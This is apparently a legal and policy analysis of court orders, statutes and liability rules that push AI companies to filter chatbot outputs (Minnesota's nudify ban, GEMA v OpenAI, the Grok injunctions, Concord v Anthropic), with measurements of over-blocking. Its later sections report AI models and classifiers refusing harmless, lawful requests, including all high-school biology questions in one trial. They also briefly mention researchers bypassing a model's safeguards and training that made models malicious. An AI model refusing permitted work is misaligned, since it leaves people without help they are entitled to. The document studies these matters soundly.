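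Civil liberties groups are divided. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supported the Minnesota bill. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, written before the law passed, argued that the Supreme Court has never allowed a broad ban on a technology because some people might misuse it. A commentator on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California did in defending its election deepfake law, which restricted political speech. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that a court had applied strict scrutiny to the California law and blocked much of it.

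### What the courts have decided so far

No ruling so far has settled whether HF 1606 is constitutional. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank of the federal trial court in Minnesota refused to issue a temporary order against the law. In a statement filed on 18 August, the US Justice Department took no side on the injunction but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

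Frank refused a longer injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Frank also declined to suspend the law while xAI appealed, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026).

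On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the Minnesota ban anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays a CBS report that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually consider the likely outcome before granting this kind of order, so it may be mildly encouraging for xAI, but it is not a ruling on the First Amendment. The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, wrote that it might clarify the limits on AI regulation. One issue is what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable. If the company must have known about the particular image, or at least been careless, it would face considerably less pressure to over-block.

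### Permission before release

A licensing law would come closest to the systems that Blackstone condemned. Mark and Scher consider a rule under which a developer must show that a model is safe before the government lets it train the model, offer it to customers or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They take their examples from the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and call the scheme an "administrative prior restraint". If the First Amendment covers AI, they would require:

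- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The list of safeguards is close to the one in *Freedman*, but it lets the developer go to court instead of requiring the censor to do so, which is weaker protection. Maryland's exhibitors could already appeal, and few did. A large AI company can afford a lawsuit more easily than a cinema owner could, but it may not want to fight the agency that will decide on its next model.

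A licence would also cover far more speech than a film permit. The agency would test how the model behaves rather than read individual replies, and it could refuse a licence until the developer added filters or retrained the model. The agency would then have mandated those filters, whatever the company called them. Mark and Scher accept that such retraining can have side effects, citing an experiment in which models trained to write insecure computer code became malicious on unrelated subjects. Training a model to pass a safety test could likewise change its lawful answers, even if no one chose to suppress them.

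They expect strict scrutiny for tests based on content, but think the government could satisfy it for biological weapons. Their main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof of an imminent attack. The ruling supports acting before harm occurs. But the ban in *Holder* covered help to listed organisations, while a licence would affect everything a model could write for anyone, so the precedent would fit a narrow rule on weapons instructions much better than a general power to approve models.

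Another difficulty is that government procedure may be too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher themselves worry. A six-month refusal would block all of the model's harmless replies as well as the dangerous ones.

China already has a system of this kind. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their services must not produce prohibited content, such as material that incites subversion of state power. A company that finds such content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

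A 2024 Chinese technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second requirement is a numerical limit on over-blocking, which neither *Freedman* nor *Poland v Parliament* sets. But it protects only questions that the state's rules treat as acceptable, so a model could meet it and still refuse every question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

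Mark and Scher's example of real censorship is the refusal of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to discuss that subject. They argue that blocking weapons instructions is more like controlling conduct. The purposes differ, but in both cases an official decides before release what a model must refuse. Americans would depend on clear standards and independent judges to keep a licence meant for blocking weapons instructions from being used for censorship.

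### Why EU law puts the question differently

Under *Poland v Parliament*, a law that leaves companies no practical alternative to filtering is itself the restriction, so EU judges do not have to decide whether a liability rule is an order, a threat or a later penalty. If an EU legislature adopted HF 1606, a court could therefore move quickly to asking whether the law was clear and proportionate and had enough safeguards for lawful images. The bill's lack of a consent exception would be a problem at that stage.

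The EU has chosen a narrower rule on the same subject. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company whose good filter misses one image could therefore still comply with the EU ban, but it would be liable in Minnesota. But the provider of a general image generator can hardly show reasonable measures without some kind of filter, so the EU would still be responsible for the restriction.

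The answer is less clear for copyright filters. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but does not explicitly require them to filter outputs. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way.

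Whether this makes a copyright filter mandatory depends on how the Commission treats companies that don't sign the copyright chapter. Refusing it is possible, since xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the Commission accepted other evidence of compliance, a signatory's filter would remain largely its own choice. If it accepted only an output filter, the code would be mandatory in practice, and a court could apply *Poland v Parliament*. The parodist would then have a good argument that the safeguards are incomplete, because the chapter requires signatories to take complaints from copyright holders but not from users whose lawful requests the filter has refused.

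## Can courts and liability rules force AI companies to filter outputs?

Courts can force AI companies to filter outputs, and some European courts already have. Even without a statute about filters, a judge can use ordinary copyright, defamation or privacy law to forbid a company to produce certain outputs again and penalise it if it does. A company whose chatbot answers millions of people can hardly obey without software that checks the answers. A liability rule can have the same effect before anyone sues if a company's only defence is to show that it took precautions.

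Some of these orders name a particular song or sentence, which a filter can search for, while others describe a kind of output and leave the company to work out which replies fit the description.

### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

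GEMA's lawyers had used simple prompts, asking ChatGPT for the lyrics of a song by its title, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words came from the model, which OpenAI had trained on all nine lyrics. Some replies came from customised versions of ChatGPT that the lawyers had told to act as an expert on song lyrics. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the results by trying their prompts repeatedly. The court considered the replies so close to the originals that the mistakes in them did not matter.

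The court held that the models themselves contained infringing copies of the lyrics, because a user could get the words back out, and that ChatGPT's replies were further infringing copies. An output filter can prevent only the copies in the replies.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the replies because a model writes nothing until someone prompts it. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, and the prompts had not supplied any of the words. Responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output, most clearly by pasting in most of a song and asking for the rest, but the court did not have to decide when it would.

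OpenAI also wanted the Munich court to apply the more lenient test that the EU's Court of Justice had used for platforms in *YouTube and Cyando*. The judges replied that the test is for companies that only help others publish, whereas OpenAI was communicating the lyrics itself. They added that OpenAI would be liable even under that test, partly because it had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised text.

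Under *YouTube and Cyando*, a platform that takes good precautions may not be infringing at all. But under the Munich court's reasoning, each copied lyric is the AI company's own infringement, however good its filter is, so a filter only reduces the number of infringements.

### Could a chatbot's reply be a parody?

The court also rejected OpenAI's defences based on copyright exceptions. It reasoned that a quotation must serve a purpose, such as defending an opinion, and that a model cannot have such a purpose. Pastiche requires artistic engagement with the earlier work, and the court held that a model has no personality to express. Its narrower reason was that GEMA's simple prompts had no artistic content either.

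These two reasons lead to different results for the song about the bad landlord. If only the model's abilities count, a chatbot could never produce a lawful pastiche, and perhaps never a lawful parody, even if the user supplied the joke. If the prompt counts too, the user's artistic purpose could make the reply lawful. The second view seems better, because people have always used tools to make parodies, and nobody expects the humour to come from the tool. But a company reading the judgment cautiously would probably block the song.

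### What the Munich order requires

The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the nine lyrics in its models and to reproduce them or make them available in a chatbot's replies. The ban on replies covers all or part of a lyric, including altered versions. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. The court refused to give OpenAI a transition period and rejected its argument that the order was disproportionate. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages.

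A matching tool that indexes the nine song lyrics could enforce most of the ban on replies. It would need to recognise altered lines as well as exact ones, and someone would have to decide how short a "part" can be. If the limit is too low, the tool will block a music student's question about a single line.

A filter would not satisfy the ban on copies inside the models, because it would hide the lyrics without removing them from the model. OpenAI told the court that it could not remove a particular text from a trained model. The judgment also records that researchers have found no complete way to stop memorised text from reaching users. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, Conventus Law expects companies to combine filters and internal guidelines with licences or retraining. A licence might be the simplest answer, since it would make both the copies and the replies lawful.

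German courts impose these fines only when the company is at fault for the breach. If one obscure prompt defeated a good filter, OpenAI could therefore argue that it had done everything reasonable. That defence would encourage OpenAI to install a strict filter, and the order does nothing to discourage over-blocking or to let users challenge a refusal. In *UPC Telekabel Wien*, by contrast, the Court of Justice required national law to let an internet provider's customers challenge a block in court.

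The ruling is not final. The litigation tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. GEMA can enforce the two bans in the meantime if it provides security of €200,000 for each, in case the appeal succeeds.

The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the decision covers only the nine lyrics. But the court's reasoning would apply to any song a model has memorised. OpenAI cannot know which copyright holder will sue next, and software that recognises nine songs can recognise a million. A narrow order can therefore lead a sensible company to build a broad filter. On 31 July 2026 the same court issued a similar order in GEMA's suit against the AI music company Suno (case 42 O 763/25). According to LG München I (2026), the order names five musical works and the chorus of a sixth, and one part forbids copying them in the United States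 to train a music model.

If higher courts agree that an AI company is the publisher of its chatbot's replies, users could also lose some protection. The EU's ban on general monitoring covers only intermediaries, and Article 17 protects only material that users upload. The six safeguards in *Poland v Parliament* would then apply to AI filters only if judges derived them directly from the Charter.

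### When a chatbot retells the news

The Court of Justice is now considering a related question about news articles, in its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which earns money from advertising, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. The publisher relies on the right that the 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

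Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the publisher's main example. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Its summary included a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics' fears for the environment, neither of which was in the article.

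Gemini can fetch web pages while it prepares an answer and base its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who had also advised the Court in *Russmedia*, notes publishers' complaints that companies take their articles without permission or payment and that readers may then use the summaries instead.

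His opinion of 3 November 2026 advises the Court to treat facts and expression differently. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that publishers have no monopoly on the news itself. A chatbot may therefore repeat facts from an article. Its use of an article can infringe the publisher's right in two situations:

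- the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall;
- the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Rijo reports that paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful. But the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, because so much of it was invented. An accurate summary could create more legal risk than a false one, so a company could increase its risk by improving its chatbot.

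Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider liable if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A service designed to retell paywalled articles would probably meet the first condition, while a general chatbot is more likely to be judged under the second.

The second condition closely resembles the test in *YouTube and Cyando*, including the words "credibly and effectively", but in that case users uploaded the infringing files. Szpunar's test would require similar precautions from a company whose own system writes the text. It is more lenient than the Munich ruling because good precautions would protect the company unless infringement was part of its business.

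Under this approach, a company that took no precautions would risk liability for its chatbot's answers. It would therefore have much the same reason to filter as a platform under Article 17, even without an order to do so. If no other precaution worked, *Poland v Parliament* suggests that a court should treat the resulting filter as imposed by the law. Szpunar also thinks EU law generally allows companies to train models on protected works unless the owners have opted out. If training is lawful, copyright holders will have to concentrate on what chatbots produce.

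### What would count as a precaution?

KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that the opinion does not specify the measures, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of copied passages, and comparing the answer with the original. This comparison is easier here than in the *GEMA* case because a chatbot that has just fetched an article still has the text when it writes its reply, so nobody has to supply an index of protected works in advance.

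However, matching words would not fully settle whether an output infringes. Suppose a 300-word article reports that Kozsó has dreamed of bringing dolphins to the lake for more than twenty years. A one-sentence answer could tell most readers everything they wanted to know, so they would no longer need the article, but it would be lawful because it contained only facts. A close paraphrase of the whole article might infringe even if it contained few matching phrases.

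A cautious company could avoid the problem by limiting all news summaries to a sentence and a link. That would protect publishers well but withhold many facts that Szpunar says are free. Elsewhere in his opinion, he argues that his approach strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests involved. The Court's press release gives no limit on how many lawful answers a provider's precautions may block.

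The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. Before Szpunar gave it, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged them to be cautious. At the hearing, a judge asked Google about the risk that a chatbot would reproduce memorised text. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems could not rule this out completely, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced particular articles. A company could therefore meet a rule requiring perfect prevention only by shutting the service down or refusing a very wide range of requests. The word "appropriate" in Szpunar's test should leave room for some mistakes.

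### False claims and fake nudes

Two orders against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, show how much the wording of an order affects the filter.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary injunction forbidding xAI to spread a claim from a post by its chatbot Grok on X. The claim was that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaigning organisation that says it is funded by donations. Violating the injunction carries the usual German fine of up to €250,000.

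This order is about as specific as an order can be, but a chatbot can word the same claim in many ways, and a list of banned phrases would miss most of them. A classifier could look for the claim's meaning, but it might also block a reply explaining that Grok once made a false claim about Campact's funding. xAI could instead correct the information Grok uses or tell it to check the facts first. Either change would be better for readers than silence about the subject and would not require an output filter.

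In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making images that undress people without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The order applied to all such images rather than to particular pictures, so Grok would have to recognise when a request involved a real person and refuse unless that person had agreed.

An image filter can detect nudity but not whether the person shown consented. xAI could ask for proof of consent, which few users would want to provide, or block all such edits of real people, which would sometimes stop adults from editing photographs of themselves. That restriction matters, but far less than the harm to people whom strangers have undressed in images. The Dutch order at least makes legality depend on consent, whereas Minnesota's law has no exception for it.

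Both cases differ from the order in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, which required Facebook to find more copies of a post that a user had written. Grok creates a new text or picture each time, so xAI has to predict what Grok might produce as well as recognise what it has produced before.

### Copyright injunctions in the United States

American courts have been much more willing to ban copyright infringement in advance than defamation or the publication of secrets. The Copyright Act expressly authorises temporary and final injunctions. Justices White and Brennan treated copyright as a special case in the Pentagon Papers decision. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the US Supreme Court explained that copyright has its own protections for free speech, including fair use, so a law that keeps to copyright's traditional limits does not usually need separate First Amendment review.

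Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh criticised this special treatment in *Freedom of Speech and Injunctions in Intellectual Property Cases* (1998). They objected to preliminary injunctions, which a judge grants before trial on a prediction that the copyright holder will win. They had little objection to final injunctions, because by then a court has decided that the material infringes.

Suppose judges correctly estimate that the copyright holder has a 70% chance of winning in each of ten cases. If they grant an injunction in all ten, about three of those injunctions will suppress speech that turns out to be lawful. Lemley and Volokh pointed out that courts would not normally accept this risk in a defamation case, even though defamation is also unprotected and reputation is also a private right. They were less worried about outright piracy, where the defendant has no serious argument for fair use.

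Courts have since accepted part of this argument. In 2001 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that retells *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of an enslaved woman. The court thought the author probably had a good fair use defence. After a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents, appeals courts also stopped assuming that every copyright infringement causes irreparable harm.

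*Garcia v. Google* (2015) involved a court order close to an upload filter. Cindy Lee Garcia appeared for five seconds in an anti-Islamic film that had provoked violent protests. The producer had misled her about the project, and she claimed copyright in her performance. A panel of federal appeals judges voted two to one to order Google to remove the film from YouTube and take reasonable steps to stop people from uploading it again. After the order had been in force for more than a year, a larger panel of the same court lifted it, finding that her copyright claim was weak and that the order had been a prior restraint on a film of public interest.

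AI filters create a problem even for final injunctions. Suppose an American court finds after a trial that a chatbot has copied "American Pie", and forbids the company to reproduce the song. Lemley and Volokh's main objection would not apply, but the judge would have ruled only on the replies in evidence. To obey the order, the company would have to compare every new reply with the song, including parodies that no judge had seen. Unlike a final injunction against an existing book, the order would cover texts that nobody has written yet, so the filter would have to make some of the decisions that courts normally make after a trial.

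A judge could reduce this problem by limiting the order to long, nearly exact passages. Fair use would rarely be an issue for such passages, and a matching tool could recognise them fairly reliably.

### The agreement between music publishers and Anthropic

The parties in *Concord v. Anthropic* resolved the question of filters by agreement, without a ruling. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced their lyrics. In one of their examples, Claude was asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and replied with words from "American Pie".

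The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, and Anthropic agreed to part of what they wanted. Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal court in northern California, approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep the guardrails it already used against copying lyrics and to apply them to new models and products. It may change them as long as it does not make them materially weaker. If the publishers find that the guardrails have failed, they can write to Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in detail, saying how it will fix the problem or that it will not. The publishers can then go to the judge.

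In March 2025 Lee refused the rest of the request, a ban on using the publishers' lyrics to train models. She found its scope too unclear and was not convinced that the publishers would suffer irreparable harm before trial.

The agreement is practical because engineers can adjust the filter without a judge's approval for each change. But it favors publishers, who can report a copied lyric through a procedure that users cannot use to report a wrongly refused song. Anthropic can loosen a filter that blocks too much only if the change does not materially weaken the protection. The agreement has no remedy for mistakes like the refusal Complete Music Update received from Claude, whether that refusal came from these guardrails or from Claude's training.

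The agreement also complicates the question of state action. Anthropic had installed the guardrails before it signed, which suggests that the filter was voluntary. But after Lee approved the agreement, the company could no longer remove them freely, so a user could argue that the court's order now keeps the filter in place. Anthropic would reply that it chose the filter and consented to the order. A court would probably find that persuasive unless the user could show that Anthropic had wanted to loosen the filter and the agreement had prevented it.

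### Barring a user altogether

In a California case from April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI asked the court to restrict a particular user instead of a type of output. She said that her former partner had used ChatGPT while stalking her, and she wanted the court to make the company block his account, prevent him from opening new ones and tell her if he tried. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but opposed the other requests.

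Blocking an account is easier than filtering its outputs, but it stops lawful replies as well as harmful ones. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. An order against one man, based on evidence about what he had done, would be much narrower than that law. Judges regularly forbid stalkers to contact their victims. But if the man is not a party to the lawsuit, the court would be restricting him without hearing his side, and OpenAI might not defend his interests, since it has already suspended him.

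A narrower order could require OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from helping him write about or locate the woman. He could still use ChatGPT for other things, such as finding a recipe, but OpenAI would have to monitor his conversations closely. It would also have to identify him if he used another name, which could mean checking other users' identities.

### Which orders are specific enough?

The Court of Justice's distinction in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* is useful even if AI companies are not hosts. A court ordering a filter should identify the unlawful material precisely enough for the company to find it without making its own legal judgment.

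| Order or test | What the company must prevent | What its software has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, lyrics | All or part of nine lyrics, including altered versions | Whether a passage is too close to one of them |
| Hamburg, Grok | One claim about Campact | Whether a reply makes the claim or only discusses it |
| Amsterdam, Grok | Images that undress people without consent | Whether the person is real and has agreed |
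| *Concord* agreement | Copying of the publishers' lyrics | Whatever the existing guardrails check for |
| Szpunar's test | Answers that replace news articles by reusing their expression | Whether an answer takes more than the facts |

The Hamburg order comes closest to the Court's standard. The Munich order is specific about the songs but less specific about how much of them a reply may contain. Deciding whether a parody may keep two lines of the chorus clearly requires legal judgment, whereas identifying a long verbatim copy does not.

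The Amsterdam order and Szpunar's test are more open-ended. A broad order is easier to defend for fake nudes than for news summaries, because fake nudes cause severe harm and blocking an edit rarely deprives the public of information. Blocking too many summaries may stop readers from learning facts that no publisher owns.

Specific orders also lose some of their advantage as they accumulate. Each copyright holder can ask for a ban on a few songs, and each judge may consider that request modest. But no judge has to examine the filter that results from hundreds of such orders, or the lawful replies it blocks.

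## How often do AI output filters block lawful material?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often their filters block lawful material. Anthropic reports that its filter for weapons instructions blocks well under 1% of requests in ordinary traffic. Several current models refuse more than a quarter of harmless test questions that resemble dangerous ones. Neither kind of figure is quite enough for a court to decide whether a filter distinguishes adequately between lawful and unlawful material, as *Poland v Parliament* requires.

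### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Researchers usually measure wrongful refusal by asking a chatbot questions it should answer and counting the refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces the method to XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts, and OR-Bench, which expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) give an example from OR-Bench in which Llama-3-8B, an older Meta model, refused a request for help with a website for debatable content "with a focus on freedom of speech".

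In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public tests, which class 5,914 of the prompts as harmless (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Two AI judges from rival companies read each answer, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both agreed. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

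Those percentages cover refusals that the models wrote themselves. Jordan counted blocks by separate classifiers in their own column. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused only 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest share of the six models, but a classifier blocked another 17.4%. Across all the tests, the classifier blocked 517 of the 5,914 harmless prompts, almost 9%. The other models had far fewer classifier blocks, and two had none.

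Nearly all these blocks came before the model had finished writing. Filters that checked a completed reply intervened only four times in about 46,000 conversations. The best recent data on wrongful blocking are therefore better evidence about prompt filters than about output filters in the strict sense. A company can use either kind to comply with a law against certain outputs, but a prompt filter can only predict what the answer would have been.

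A high refusal rate can be a good sign if the refused requests were dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, using 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Each set describes the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

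They then scored each model with Youden's J, which here is the share of the riskiest prompts it refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, while one that refuses 85% of the riskiest prompts and 6% of the harmless ones scores 0.79. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, at about 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts.

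Youden's J fits the legal question better than a refusal rate does, because it measures how well a system distinguishes two kinds of request. But even the riskiest prompts in this test may be lawful. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might want for an antidote.

Safety does not seem to require over-blocking. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 freely downloadable models, most of them small or fairly old, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and resisting harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, both figures were below 1%.

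Explaining a legitimate purpose may not prevent refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models became more likely to refuse harmless prompts when told they were assisting with criminal-law work.

### Political and controversial subjects

In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave six chatbots 268 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as transgender athletes and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts that year and about 25% when the think tank repeated the test in 2025, according to FIRE. The 2024 report, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, found that chatbots would often argue one side of a question but not the other.

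The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) covered eight chatbots and found that outright refusal had become rare by October 2025. It also found modest evidence that chatbots add arguments against the position they were asked to defend, which the report calls soft moderation and which a count of refusals does not capture.

AI models still often refuse to write criticism of some governments. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of how models respond to requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. A person in Germany who wants a satirical poem about an authoritarian government may therefore get a refusal, even though German law permits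 the poem. The Board suggested that the models could be spreading restrictive governments' domestic speech restrictions to other countries.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a ban on particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused only about 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. The refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, so someone who never asked about China would rarely have seen one.

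Auditors have to infer whether a filter or the model's training caused a refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) attributes error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and attributes refusals whose wording varies to training. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though a model can also learn to repeat a stock phrase.

### What companies report about their own filters

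Anthropic has published more figures on its classifiers than most companies have on theirs. Its first "constitutional classifiers", which screen for material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

For the next version, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same number as the share of all real traffic that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. That is low, but the figure does not show how many of the flags were wrong.

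A filter with a low average error rate can still have a high one for people who work near the forbidden subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

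Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a more extreme example. Its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But an anonymous tester reported in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* that, in a small trial, the system blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also found refusal rates well above 5% on standard medical exam questions.

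Anthropic had expected this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic and did not want to delay the release. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in August. The over-blocking in June resulted largely from where Anthropic chose to set the threshold, and two months of work removed most of it.

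Government pressure pushed toward stricter filtering. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked closely with the government and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Whether or not officials asked for that particular classifier, it burdened programmers who had done nothing wrong.

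System cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model, usually give a more favourable picture. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that its Mythos Preview model had refused only 0.06% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.71% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In July Anthropic said that Opus 5 refused harmless requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model. Jordan's results support that claim for the model's own refusals, but they also show why it is incomplete, since a classifier can block a question that the model would have answered.

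### Why parody and quotation are hard to recognise

Copyright filters have another problem, which is that the words of a reply often do not determine whether it is lawful. Suppose a song contains the line "I will love you till the morning comes". A copy might change one word, to "I shall love you till the morning comes". A parody about a bad landlord might change two, to "I will sue you till the plumber comes". A filter that looks for the exact line misses both. If engineers allow two changed words per line so that the filter catches slightly altered copies, it also catches the parody.

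Comparing meanings instead of words would separate those two lines, but it would create other errors. A French translation of the whole song and a summary of its story both resemble the original in meaning. The translation would usually infringe, even though it shares no run of words with the original, while the summary would usually be lawful because copyright does not protect ideas or facts. Henderson and colleagues suggested that a better filter would look for changes that are unlikely to be fair use, such as translations and abridgements, while allowing parody and factual content. They admitted that fair use is too loosely defined to turn fully into software.

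Parody is especially hard to filter because it has to resemble its target for the audience to recognize what it mocks. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though it took the song's opening line. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) uses the case to argue that copyright law sometimes permits, and even encourages, an output to draw heavily on an existing work. A filter that treats heavy borrowing as infringement is therefore especially likely to block successful parodies, even when they are lawful.

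Whether a quotation is lawful depends on what the user does with it. Six lines of a song may be lawful in a critic's review and unlawful on a mug, but the chatbot's reply is the same in both cases. The user might explain the purpose in the prompt, but the filter cannot check it. The reply also doesn't show how the use would affect the original's market, which is another part of the fair use test.

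Engineers therefore tend to use the length of a match as a substitute. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) treats any word-for-word match above a chosen length as risky and has a model rewrite the passage instead of blocking it. This keeps the facts available, which suits news summaries, but it doesn't work for quotations, which must keep the original wording.

Older tests found many errors even when the legal answer was clear. In *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), researchers asked models for passages from books, some still in copyright and some in the public domain. GPT-4 wrongly refused public-domain text 18–19% of the time, and GPT-3.5 between 35% and 91% of the time, depending on the test. But only 1% of GPT-3.5's answers wrongly supplied protected text, compared with about 7% for GPT-4. Sometimes a model correctly gave an old book's publication date and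 then claimed that the book was still in copyright. Both models are long out of date, but the test was also easier than judging parody, because a list of publication dates could have answered most of the questions.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when the filter is accurate

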